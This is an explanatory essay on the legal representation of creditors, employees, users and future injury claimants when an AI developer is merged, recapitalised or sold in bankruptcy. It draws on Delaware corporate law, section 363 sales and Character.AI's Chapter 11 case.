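# How creditors, employees, users and the public are represented when an AI developer is sold, restructured or recapitalised

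## Who decides when an AI developer changes hands

An AI developer is a company that trains artificial-intelligence models and sells access to them or builds products on them. It can change owners, bring in new investors, sell off its parts or go bankrupt. The law treats these events mainly as business between the company's board of directors, its shareholders and whoever provides the money. A deal can also harm or benefit people and groups who hold no shares, referred to here as affected parties. They include lenders waiting for repayment, people suing over an injury, employees, users whose conversations are stored on the company's servers, and a public that may have relied on the company's promises about safety. How much say affected parties get depends first on the kind of deal.

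### Kinds of deal

A buyer can take the whole company by buying the shares from their holders or by merging with it. The developer's contracts, debts and lawsuits generally come with it. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over Musk's AI start-up xAI by merger in February 2026. Reuters, in *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX and xAI in $1tn mega deal*, put xAI's value in the deal at $250 billion.

In an asset sale, the buyer picks what it wants, such as the models, the brand and the customer accounts, and the seller keeps the rest, often including its debts. Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, announced such a sale on December 2, 2026. A new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, is to get the brand, website, apps and AI models (Character.AI Team, 2026, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*). The price is $24.7 million in cash,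 or about $32 million with other consideration (CNA, *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*).

A recapitalisation changes a company's mix of shares, debt and control rights, and the owners may stay the same. OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those it affects. In a public offering, a company sells shares to outside investors and lists them on a stock exchange. Anthropic (2026) did this in November, pricing 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. Nearly all the shares were new, so nearly all the money went to the company rather than its earlier backers.

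In a licence-and-hire deal, a buyer licenses a developer's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. Disney's dealings with Character.AI come close to this. According to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish business report that cites Reuters, 66 of the 86 employees had gone to Disney. Disney also bid $20 million for a non-exclusive licence.

Two more kinds of deal happen in bankruptcy. In a section 363 sale, named after a section of the US Bankruptcy Code, a court approves the sale of a bankrupt company's assets before or without a full plan for its debts. Both Character.AI transactions were section 363 sales. A reorganisation plan usually keeps the company alive and rewrites what it owes. There is no well-known example of an AI reorganisation plan so far. As of June 2026, the law firm Morgan Lewis had found virtually no bankruptcy cases over AI assets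 to guide the courts (*Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, 2026).

### The default rule in Delaware

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its internal decisions, wherever it does business. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, as law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) note in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are structured under Delaware law. xAI's merger with SpaceX, however, took effect through a filing in Nevada, according to BetaNews' *SpaceX absorbs xAI in $1.25T merger ahead of record IPO this year* (2026).

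Under section 251 of Delaware's corporation law, *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations*, the board must first adopt a resolution that approves the merger agreement and declares it advisable. The company then sends the agreement, or a summary, to every stockholder at least 20 days before a meeting to vote on it. The merger passes if the holders of a majority of all outstanding voting stock support it, so not voting has the same effect as voting against it.

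A sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets is decided in much the same way, under section 271 of the Delaware Code, *Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure*. The board sets the terms, and holders of a majority of the voting stock must authorise them. The board may still drop the sale after that vote, subject to whatever it has promised the buyer.

Shareholders do not get a vote on every deal. If a large company buys a small developer with new stock amounting to no more than 20 per cent of its existing common shares, and leaves its own charter and shares unchanged, the buyer's shareholders need not vote. Section 271 probably doesn't require a shareholder vote on many licence-and-hire deals either, because a company that grants a non-exclusive licence still owns its models, and its staff are not its property. A board could therefore give up most of what made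 the company valuable without asking shareholders.

Neither section gives lenders, employees or users notice or a vote. Creditors rely on their contracts. A bank can make its loan repayable on any change of control, or it can take a pledge over particular assets. Under section 272, the board can grant a pledge and the lender can enforce it by having the assets sold, both without a shareholder vote. If the pledged assets include a trained model, the lender has a large say in who runs that model next. A person injured by a chatbot has no such contract and can only sue, and users' contracts are terms of service that the company wrote.

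Government agencies can intervene in a deal. Competition authorities review large mergers. In the SpaceX deal, Reuters noted that NASA, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies hold contracts with the company and have some authority to review its acquisitions for national security and other risks. These reviews protect competition and security, but users who object to the new owner's privacy practices and employees who object to its safety record have no part in them.

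### How a Chapter 11 case and a section 363 sale run

Creditors' position changes when the company cannot pay. A Chapter 11 case, the usual US bankruptcy for a business that hopes to carry on, begins when the company files a petition with a federal bankruptcy court. The filing triggers an automatic stay, which freezes most efforts to collect old debts (U.S. Courts, *Chapter 11*). Management usually stays in charge as "debtor in possession", but becomes a fiduciary with most of a trustee's duties to the bankruptcy estate, which is everything the company owns, held for distribution to those it owes. The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who monitors the case, ordinarily appoints a committee of unsecured creditors. If the company wants to sell under section 363, it asks the court to approve bidding rules, often with a first bidder, called the stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum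 for the others. The company then sends out notice of the sale with a deadline for objections, receives rival bids, holds an auction and names a winner. The judge hears the objections and approves or refuses the sale.

Character.AI's case shows how fast a bankruptcy sale can move. The company filed for Chapter 11 on October 12, 2026, with Disney as the stalking horse, or initial bidder, and the court approved the bidding rules on November 4. The Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set deadlines of November 18 for objections and November 24 for bids, and scheduled the auction for December 1. The hearing is now set for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close at the end of December, 80 days after it filed. The company said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which gave it a reason to hurry.

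Objections to the sale were due six days before bids, when nobody outside the process could know who the buyer would be. After the auction, parties could still object to how it was conducted, to changes to the stalking-horse agreement, to the winner's ability to perform and, unless the stalking horse won, to the winner itself. They could no longer contest whether the company should sell these assets in this way.

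Under section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a successful appeal does not undo a sale to a good-faith buyer unless a court had paused the sale in the meantime (govinfo). The court can also let the buyer take the assets free and clear of other people's interests if any one of five conditions holds, for instance that the holder consents or that the interest is in genuine dispute. Claimants must then generally seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the buyer. Character.AI asked for its assets to be sold on these terms to the fullest extent the law allows. Its two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, while the company estimated its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to Daily Sabah's *AI startup Character.ai files for bankruptcy protection* (2026). Unless other assets fill the gap, creditors will bear a loss and shareholders can expect nothing.

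Creditors have more say over a reorganisation plan than over a section 363 sale, because they vote on the plan. The company must first publish a disclosure statement with enough information for an informed vote. A class of creditors accepts the plan if those in favour hold at least two-thirds of the money owed to the class and make up more than half of its members. If the plan cuts anyone's rights, at least one affected class must accept it before the judge can confirm it. In a section 363 sale, creditors can object but don't vote, and the judge decides. Users can vote on a plan only if the company owes them money.

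### What a developer has that others care about

Most of a developer's value lies in assets that are easy to copy and staff who can leave. The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, matter most because whoever holds them can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. A developer may not own everything its model needs. Morgan Lewis describes a mixture of proprietary code and data with components, datasets and services that belong to others. In bankruptcy, a company may be unable to transfer a non-exclusive licence without the licensor's consent, and in the federal circuit that includes Delaware it may need that consent even to keep the licence. A software supplier can therefore have something close to a veto over a sale, which it can use for commercial reasons, while the product's users have no veto.

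In Character.AI's bankruptcy sale, user data is the asset that worries most people outside the company. According to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the platform had 200 million registered accounts at its peak, and state attorneys general believe that many of the chats include disclosures about health and other intimate matters. The current sale covers 21 million accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company says that the data moves with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, and that no account of anyone under 18 will transfer. Because its privacy policy allowed disclosure of user data in a sale of the business, while a notice on its website told users that it did not sell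 personal information for money, the judge ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman, a neutral adviser to the court.

An AI developer's safety staff test its models and can argue against releasing them, but the company doesn't own these people and can't sell them as assets. A deal can keep the team together, split it up or leave it behind in a shell company, and a buyer that wants only the product has little reason to pay for the team.

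The company's commitments to the public are the hardest to transfer. Anthropic's stated mission is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, and because it is a PBC, its directors must weigh its public benefit. But a charter binds only the company that adopted it, so someone who bought just the models would not be bound by it. Published safety policies are weaker, because a company can usually rewrite them. In the Character.AI case, the seller's announcement describes the buyer as committed to the same safety and privacy standards. Whether anyone could enforce that would depend on the terms of the contract and the court's order.

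### Five powers

Five powers separate a group that can influence a deal from one that only reads about it.

The first power is to be notified in time to act. Tenants have it if they get a letter saying their building is for sale, but not if they learn of the sale from the new landlord. The second is to investigate by seeing documents and questioning people. A member of a housing association who may inspect its accounts can check whether repairs cost what the board claims.

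Investigation takes time and skill, so a third power is to have advisers paid for. Divorce courts sometimes order the richer spouse to cover the other's legal fees, because a hearing is lopsided when only one side has a lawyer. The same problem arises in a corporate deal. To object to the Character.AI sale, a person had to file a written objection that complied with the bankruptcy rules with a court in Wilmington, state its specific basis and serve it on the lawyers for the company and for Disney, among others. Any user could read the notice on the company's blog, but few would have known how to object or had time to learn in the two weeks available.

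The fourth power is to be heard by whoever decides, as neighbours are when they speak at a planning meeting about an extension next door. The planners must listen but may still approve the extension. The last power is to block the deal or sue over it. A husband or wife who co-owns the family home can block its sale by refusing to sign. Suing is a weaker power because it requires standing, the legal right to bring or join a court case over the matter, and a judge who will act before the deal closes.

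A party can have some powers over a deal without having others. A shareholder in a Delaware merger gets notice and a vote but no paid adviser, and a secured lender may be able to force a sale without having had a hearing.

### Considered or represented

A board can take people into account without giving them any of these powers. Directors of a PBC have a duty to do so, while directors of an ordinary Delaware company have some room to, although McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that law and custom both push them towards profit. In both cases the directors decide what the interests of users or the public are and how much weight to give them, and shareholders choose the directors. For this reason, McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the PBC form does little by itself to stop a company from treating the public benefit as a pretext.

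A group is represented when someone who acts for it, and whose job does not depend on the deal going through, holds at least one of the five powers. That person might be a lawyer for a creditors' committee, an attorney general or a director elected by employees. This is different from having a board consider the group's interests. A board that has considered its users and sold their data anyway may well have done its duty, but a representative with a right to be heard can make it defend that choice in court.

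Anthropic has a trust that can elect directors. Its trustees are meant to serve the public, but the public does not choose them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe other models, such as credit unions, whose customers elect the board, and worker cooperatives, whose employees do. They also suggest that AI safety organisations or the government might appoint a director or two.

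## The case for representing people who hold no shares, and the case against

The argument for giving affected parties a representative in a corporate deal has four premises:

1. Deals move risk onto people who did not agree to carry it.
2. Shareholders, who approve the deals, do not bear that risk.
3. Contracts, liability and regulation leave part of it uncovered.
4. A representative would reduce what is left at an acceptable cost.

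A person can accept the first three and still reject the fourth, and several of the best-known critics do roughly that.

### Risks that a deal moves

If a buyer borrows heavily to pay for a developer and puts the debt on the company, the company becomes more likely to fail, and its staff, suppliers and customers bear that risk even though their contracts have not changed. A sale can also break unwritten promises. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) traces this idea to Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers, who wrote about hostile takeovers in 1988. Employees may work hard for years because they trust managers to keep them on. If a new owner dismisses them and keeps the savings, part of the price that shareholders received has come from the employees.

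People agree to these risks to very different degrees. A bank sets its interest rate to match the risk and can forbid further borrowing. Users accept terms of service, though few read them and none can change them. Someone hurt by another person's misuse of a model has not agreed to any risk.

Some groups that are not traditional investors already have plenty of power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, uses the word "superstakeholders" for staff and technology partners who have a large stake in a developer's future profits. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors behind the firing soon left. Engineers with valuable equity don't need a representative to make a board listen, so the case for representation is stronger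 for people who have no equity and can't credibly threaten to leave.

### How much shareholders can lose

Limited liability caps a shareholder's loss at the value of the shares. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to pay the damages a court might order. Suppose a developer has $1 billion in assets and a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so a $50 million safeguard that removed the risk would be worth buying for society as a whole. But the company can lose only its $1 billion, an expected loss of $10 million, so its shareholders are better off without the safeguard.

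A deal can widen the gap between a developer's expected loss and the expected harm to others, even if the technology stays the same. If the developer's owners pay themselves $500 million out of its assets, the company's expected loss falls to $5 million, while the expected harm is still $100 million. Pledging the assets to a new lender has a similar effect, because the lender gets paid before the victims do.

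Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, assessed which AI developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, not as an estimate of the harm AI could do. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive it easily because they had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would plausibly go bankrupt. Anthropic might too, though Trout thought it the most likely of the start-ups to raise more money. OpenAI might or might not survive, depending on whether its investors put in more money or tried to get out, and xAI looked safer because it had Elon Musk's fortune behind it.

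Those judgements rest on 2025 valuations, which are far out of date. Anthropic's public offering valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar claims, or $1.1 trillion without them (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026). xAI is now part of SpaceX, which listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion (Business Today, *Anthropic IPO*).

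| Developer | Valuation in Trout's test | Valuation in 2026 | $20 billion as a share of value, then and now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $60 billion | about $1.5 trillion | 33% → 1.3% |
| OpenAI | $300 billion | $1.25 trillion | 6.7% → 1.6% |
| xAI | $80 billion | $1.77 trillion (all of SpaceX) | 25% → 1.1% |

On these numbers, none of the three looks unable to pay a $20 billion judgment. Anthropic could probably pay in cash, since its offering and a private share sale raised about $119.5 billion, nearly all of it for the company (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026)).

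Still, a valuation is a guess about future profits, and it can't be paid out to victims. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $70 billion on computing over the next 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030, according to Business Today's report on its prospectus. If Anthropic went bankrupt, suppliers with claims under those contracts would generally compete with injured people for the same assets. An accident that caused $20 billion in damages would also frighten investors, so a developer might be unable to raise money just when it needed it. A disaster costing several hundred billion dollars could be more than any developer could pay for.

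Trout concludes that being judgment-proof is not the industry's main problem. The simple model assumes that a company cares only about its current assets, not the future profits it would lose in bankruptcy. Trout puts more weight on the race for market share, the neglect of safety research whose benefits competitors would share, and the overconfidence of founders. If this is right, the premise about shareholders is weak for a developer with excellent prospects but strong for one that is failing. Character.AI's sales look unlikely to cover its debts, so any further loss falls on creditors, including people with injury claims.

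### What contracts, liability and regulation leave out

The usual argument against representing these people is that other laws protect them. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001), cite labour and pension law for workers, product-safety and liability law for consumers, and environmental law for the public. They think these rules, together with contracts, protect people better than a role in running the company would.

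Liability law works only if someone can pay. According to Trout, brokers expect existing insurance policies to cover most AI mishaps seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots. But the same policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Regulation also has limits. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose work *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* builds on, argue that governments cannot make companies pay for every harm they cause. Some harms are also cheaper to avoid than to clean up, and only the company can avoid them.

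From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, during a wave of hostile takeovers, most American states passed constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider employees, customers, suppliers, creditors and communities when deciding whether to sell the company. Business lobbies pushed for these laws, and in Pennsylvania the steelworkers' union and the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, backed them too. The statutes don't explain how to weigh one group against another. Only Connecticut required directors to consider these interests, and in 2010 it made this optional by changing "shall" to "may". Delaware never adopted such a statute.

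Bebchuk and colleagues studied how directors used this freedom. They collected every private equity acquisition of a public company that was announced between 2000 and 2019 and worth at least $50 million. They kept only those where the target was incorporated in a state with a constituency statute that applied automatically, and excluded deals where the buyer already owned 20 per cent or more. This left 110 deals in 17 states, including the sales of Heinz and the computer-storage company EMC. They chose private equity because such buyers often cut jobs, so a director who cared about employees would have had a reason to ask for protection. For each deal, they read the merger agreement and the proxy statement, which explains the deal to shareholders before they vote.

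Directors had time and leverage. The median deal took nearly six months from first contact with the buyer to signing, and the price or terms improved during that time in 78 per cent of deals. Shareholders received an average premium of 30 per cent over the earlier share price. The median executive team received about $13 million for its shares and another $8 million in payments connected with their jobs. In a third of the deals, the buyer committed in advance to keep the chief executive or other top executives.

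Employees got much less. In 97 per cent of deals, the agreement put no limit on layoffs. About two-thirds promised to maintain pay and benefits for staff who stayed, typically for 12 months, but 94 per cent of all agreements barred employees and other outsiders from enforcing promises made for their benefit. No deal protected suppliers, creditors or the environment. Eight per cent included a vague pledge to keep the headquarters where it was. Customers gained something in one of the 110 deals, the sale of Gevity HR, in which the buyer promised not to violate the company's existing privacy policy. This clause is the most relevant in the sample to users of an AI service, and it shows that a seller can get such a promise.

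The study has no comparison group of deals in states without these statutes. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that they don't need one, because if directors obtained almost nothing for other groups, the statutes cannot have produced much. The possibility that directors protected employees by refusing some offers is harder to rule out, because the sample excludes refused offers. Bebchuk and colleagues think this unlikely, since a director worried about layoffs could usually have negotiated a limit on them and still taken the money. They also considered and rejected four other explanations for the results, namely unclear statutes, the need for shareholder approval, the influence of Delaware's case law and a shareholder-first culture. They attribute the results to directors' incentives. Shareholders elect directors, directors own shares, and a protection that costs the buyer money may lower the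 price.

A duty to consider others may not do better than permission. Only one deal in the sample fell under Connecticut's mandatory version, and its terms were like the rest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that a public benefit corporation's directors must balance interests, but under Delaware law the courts defer to how they do it, and the people they are meant to consider cannot sue. Bebchuk and Kastiel, with Anna Toniolo, similarly argued that the leaders of Twitter, a Delaware company, ignored their own public commitments to employees and others when they sold it to Musk (JD Supra's *The Horror, the Horror*), but did not accuse them of breaking the law.

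This evidence supports the claims that other protections leave a gap and that asking boards to fill it does not work. It doesn't show that a representative would do better, because none of the 110 deals had one.

### Would a representative be worth the cost?

One long-standing objection is that a director who must serve both shareholders and employees is accountable to neither, because the director can answer complaints from one group by citing the interests of the other. Bebchuk and Tallarita argue in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that executives favour serving everyone partly because it frees them from investor pressure. The economist Colin Mayer replies in *Shareholderism Versus Stakeholderism* that directors routinely make trade-offs, even in a company run only for shareholders. Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout, in *Director Accountability* (2001), cite social science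 evidence that people are often trustworthy without any incentive to be. The private equity deals are evidence against their view, because directors were free to protect other people's interests and almost none did.

Mayer also argues that the critics describe directors in the present system, where shareholders have the power, and overlook what a different system could do. This is a fair point, and it favours changing who appoints directors. Hansmann and Kraakman distinguish a fiduciary model, in which directors look after everyone at their own discretion, as the constituency statutes imagined, from a representative model, in which each group appoints its own board members. They reject both. They argue that the representative model produces slow, poor decisions because people with different interests have to agree, and that employees alone disagree about a great deal, while investors and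 employees together disagree about more. Their main example is Germany, where employees elect half of the supervisory board in the largest companies, though Hansmann and Kraakman wrote before the best studies of worker directors. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor, in *Re-imagining Stakeholder Governance*, replies that shareholders have also become a very mixed group, and nobody takes that as a reason to stop them voting.

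Neither objection has much force against a representative who sits outside the board. A lawyer for a company's users has one client. If that lawyer can read the documents, question the buyer and speak to the judge, but has no vote, the directors can still decide without the lawyer's consent. A group that holds a veto, however, can use it to extract money for itself.

An outside representative adds delay and fees. Delay is very expensive for a company that is running out of cash. At the rate Character.AI was losing money, an extra month to investigate the sale of user data would cost about a fifth of the cash that its two sales are due to bring in. Most of that would come out of payments to creditors, some of whom may be injured users. A solvent company would lose much less. If a typical sale takes nearly six months to negotiate, a representative who starts early could finish a month's investigation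 before anyone signs. The buyer and seller would lose some secrecy, which matters to them because leaks can move share prices and unsettle staff. A duty of confidentiality would reduce that problem, but it would weaken representatives if it stopped them from talking to the people they represent.

Representatives can also end up serving someone other than the people they represent. One who hopes for another appointment has a reason not to annoy the companies and law firms that arrange such deals. According to Anthropic's lawyers, only the company itself and large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue over the trust that elects its directors. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out, shareholders are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing something unsafe but profitable. The case for representation still holds despite the risk of capture, but because of that risk, whoever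 negotiates the deal should not choose the representative, set the fee or be the only one able to complain.

The most serious objection is that safety is a job for regulators. A user representative in one merger can't set a standard for the whole industry, and a company that promises to look after everyone may persuade legislators that they don't need to act. Bebchuk and Tallarita make this argument, though they also want stronger legal protection for the people involved. Matteo Gatti and Chrystin Ondersma, in *The Perils of a Stakeholderist Corporate Law Reform*, add that executives would adopt only the changes they liked. In their view, a reform of corporate law would shift power only if it were mandatory, specific and enforceable, and such a reform would be no easier to pass than regulation.

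Defenders reply that regulation alone is unlikely to be enough. Wachtell Lipton's *Professor Bebchuk’s Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020) quotes the Financial Times columnist Martin Wolf, who called it "hopeless to rely on regulation alone" when business spends so much on lobbying against it. Wachtell Lipton, a law firm that advises boards, recommends trusting boards more, which the private equity study gives little reason to do. The firm also calls sweeping new laws unnecessary if companies adopt its approach, which is close to what Bebchuk and Tallarita fear. William Savitt and Aneil Kovvali make a more modest case in *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance*. They think a broader view of a board's job won't solve every problem but is better than carrying on as before.

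In AI, company promises have not stopped legislation. Anthropic and OpenAI both had unusual governance structures and public missions while California and New York were working on the catastrophic-risk bills that Trout cites, and both bills have since become law. Stricter laws might have passed otherwise. Still, a regulator can set a safety standard for every developer, while a representative can ask whether a specific buyer will keep a particular promise and whether the price leaves enough to compensate people who have been injured. The critics' objections apply mostly to vague duties that boards enforce against themselves. A right to notice, documents and a hearing could meet Gatti and Ondersma's test if the law made it compulsory and let people go to court when a company ignored it.

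### Who can choose a spokesman

Some affected groups can appoint a representative and dismiss one who does badly. Lenders know who they are and how much the company owes them, so they can hire a lawyer together. Employees are on a payroll and can hold a vote. People who have already sued can replace their lawyers, whose interests may differ from theirs.

Users are harder to organise. The company could hold an election by email, but the Character.AI sale covers 21 million accounts, and most of their owners have too little at stake to study the candidates, so a small, motivated minority would probably decide the result. Someone who has shared intimate details with a chatbot may also prefer not to join a public campaign about it. A court or a public official may have to choose the representative, with users free to object.

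Future victims can't choose a representative when an AI developer is sold, because nobody knows yet who they will be. A buyer might remove a model's safeguards, for example, and someone might use the model to cause harm three years later. The law has dealt with similar problems. A purpose trust, which pursues an aim and has no named beneficiaries, needs someone with the power to enforce it, and a court will appoint that person if the founder hasn't. US bankruptcy courts also appoint representatives for people who may fall ill from asbestos years after a company has gone.

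Groups that already have a spokesman can't be relied on to speak for future victims, because their interests conflict. Money set aside from a sale for later injuries doesn't go to today's creditors, and requiring the buyer to keep the safeguards may lower the price, so a lender's lawyer should oppose both. Future victims would therefore need a representative who is appointed and paid separately. Since they could never dismiss that representative, the court itself would have to check the representative's work.

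## Committees of creditors and injured claimants

In a US bankruptcy, some affected parties are represented by an official committee, which the company does not choose and cannot dismiss. A government official picks a small group of creditors to act for everyone with the same kind of claim, and the bankruptcy estate pays for their lawyers and accountants. Committee members can question managers, read contracts and oppose a sale in front of the judge. Their aim is to get creditors paid, so they rarely care who ends up with a developer's models, beyond the price.

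### How a committee forms

Unsecured creditors have no pledge over any particular asset. They include suppliers with unpaid invoices, customers waiting for refunds and people with injury claims. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* requires the US Trustee to appoint a committee of them "as soon as practicable" after a Chapter 11 case opens. Seats ordinarily go to the seven largest creditors willing to serve. When Congress wrote the law in 1978, it considered and rejected letting creditors elect the committee. Courts appointed the committees until the US Trustee took over in 1986.

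Creditors who feel that the committee does not represent them can ask the judge to change its membership or order an additional committee. In the bankruptcy of Enviva, a maker of wood pellets, the judge ordered a seat for the bondholders' trustee, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *§ 1102*, a digest of rulings. The digest also covers Cinemex, a 2025 Florida case in which the judge declined to appoint a committee. That case was under subchapter V, a shorter form of Chapter 11 for small companies. A start-up with only a few million dollars of debt could also be left without a committee, and its creditors would have to protect their own interests.

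Government bodies generally cannot sit on a committee, so a state that is suing a developer has to act on its own behalf. Committee members must give other creditors with the same kind of claim access to information and invite their comments, so a family with one lawsuit and no seat can still learn something about what the committee is doing.

Character.AI's case shows how little time a committee can have. The company had more than 200 parties on its list of creditors, and on October 13, the day after it filed, the US Trustee had not yet appointed a committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). A committee appointed on October 26, two weeks into the case, would have had nine days before the judge approved the bidding rules and 23 days before objections to the sale were due. In that time it would have had to hire lawyers, get the judge's approval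 for them and learn the business.

### What a committee can find out, and who pays

The U.S. Code allows a committee to investigate the company's conduct, assets, debts and finances, and whether the business is worth continuing. A committee can also help write a reorganisation plan and ask for a trustee to replace the managers. Under Rule 2004 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, a judge can let a committee require almost anyone with relevant knowledge, including former owners, lenders and bidders, to hand over documents or answer questions under oath. Once a lawsuit on the subject has begun, the narrower rules of ordinary litigation usually apply instead.

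A committee could obtain an AI developer's incident reports and safety tests if they were relevant to its liabilities. Users and campaign groups have no right to see this evidence, and the committee would normally have to keep it confidential.

Committees mainly look for money that the estate could recover. US law lets an estate reclaim payments that an insolvent company made without getting fair value, going back two years under federal bankruptcy law and usually four under state law. Character.AI blamed high development costs for its failure, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. But its core team had also left for Google, and most of its remaining staff later went to Disney, according to The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale* (2026). Under Disney's bid, those former employees would help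 run the platform during the handover (dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026)). A committee could ask what the company received each time and where the money went. The answers could matter to creditors even if neither deal was improper.

Any claim found in an investigation belongs to the estate, so the company's managers decide whether to sue. If they refuse without a good reason, the committee can ask the judge for permission to sue in the estate's name. This matters most when the potential defendants are the managers themselves or the investors who appointed them.

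A committee can hire lawyers, accountants and "other agents", which would include engineers, if a majority of its members attend the meeting and the judge approves. The United States Code Annotated's *Limitation on compensation of professional persons* (2017) permits any reasonable terms, such as hourly rates, a fixed fee or a share of what the adviser recovers. Under the U.S. Code, the judge reviews the bills and may award only reasonable pay. These fees are paid as a cost of the case, before unsecured creditors get anything.

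Lenders can limit a committee's work. A bankrupt company usually needs new loans, or permission to spend cash it has already pledged, and lenders agree only if the company follows a budget. The budget typically reserves a fixed amount for professional fees and a much smaller sum, often well under half a million dollars, for investigating the lenders. The court order also sets a deadline for challenging the pledges made to them, commonly about 60 days after the committee forms. Judges must approve these terms, and committees often negotiate more generous ones. The cap on investigating lenders does not apply to investigations of former owners, but a tight overall budget can limit those too.

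### A voice without a veto

Any "party in interest" may raise any issue in a Chapter 11 case and speak to the judge about it. The U.S. Code lists seven examples, including creditors, shareholders and their committees, but leaves the list open.

In *Truck Insurance Exchange v. Kaiser Gypsum Co., Inc., et al* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court settled part of what "party in interest" covers. Kaiser Gypsum and its parent company had sold products containing asbestos and faced tens of thousands of lawsuits. They agreed a reorganisation plan with the injured claimants, various other creditors and every insurer except Truck, which had to pay up to $500,000 on each insured claim. To prevent fraud, the plan required people with uninsured claims to disclose their related claims against other companies. It did not require this of people with insured claims, whom Truck would be paying. The lower courts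 refused to hear Truck's objections because the plan left its insurance contracts unchanged. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, holding that a party qualifies if the proceedings might directly and adversely affect it, whatever the merits of its objection. Qualifying gives a party the right to be heard, but not a vote on the plan or a veto over it.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that nobody else had much reason to object to the plan, because the companies were shedding their liabilities and the claimants did not want to make it harder to collect. The same could happen when a bankrupt developer sells its models to a careless buyer. The developer would want the sale to close and its creditors would want the money, so the people with a reason to object would be those the buyer might later harm.

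Truck, however, had money at stake. All seven parties on the statutory list either have a financial interest in the estate or represent someone who does, and the Court declined to say how far the right to be heard extends to "peripheral parties". A chatbot user with a refund or damages claim is a creditor and can be heard. A judge who heard users concerned only about where their conversations will go, or a safety organisation that distrusts the buyer's security, would be going further than the Supreme Court has.

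### Injured people, present and future

Suppliers and injured people usually rank equally, but they have different interests. A supplier may accept less to keep a customer. Injury claims also tend to be disputed, and every dollar the court allows on them reduces what suppliers receive, so a committee of suppliers could gain by arguing that the injuries are exaggerated. In cases with many victims, the US Trustee or the judge can create a separate committee of tort claimants, meaning people who say the company wrongfully harmed them.

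When PG&E, a Californian electricity utility, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 over wildfires that its equipment had started, the victims had a separate committee. It got them a settlement of $13.5 billion, but about half of that was in PG&E shares, so they still bore the risk of a fall in the share price. The victims' trust had to sell shares to pay them, and payments eventually reached about 70 per cent of approved claims.

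Character.AI has far fewer injured claimants. The company has faced several lawsuits blaming its chatbots for suicide, self-harm and other harm to teenagers, and settled five of them earlier this year, according to dpa-AFX. A second set of lawyers and accountants would be hard to justify for so small a group in an estate of that size.

The law's most developed model for representing people whose injuries have not yet appeared comes from asbestos, which can take up to 40 years to cause disease. Section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code allows an asbestos company to fund a trust that takes over all present and future claims, in return for an order that stops people from suing the company. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the safeguards, the judge must appoint a representative for future claimants, the trust must treat similar present and future claims in substantially the same way,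 and at least 75 per cent of current claimants must approve. In practice the company often proposes the representative, so capture is a risk here too.

Section 524(g) applies only to asbestos. But the federal appeals court that covers Delaware had already held in 1985, in the Amatex case, that future claimants have enough at stake to need representation and that a judge can appoint someone to represent them. A Delaware judge could probably do the same in an AI developer's bankruptcy.

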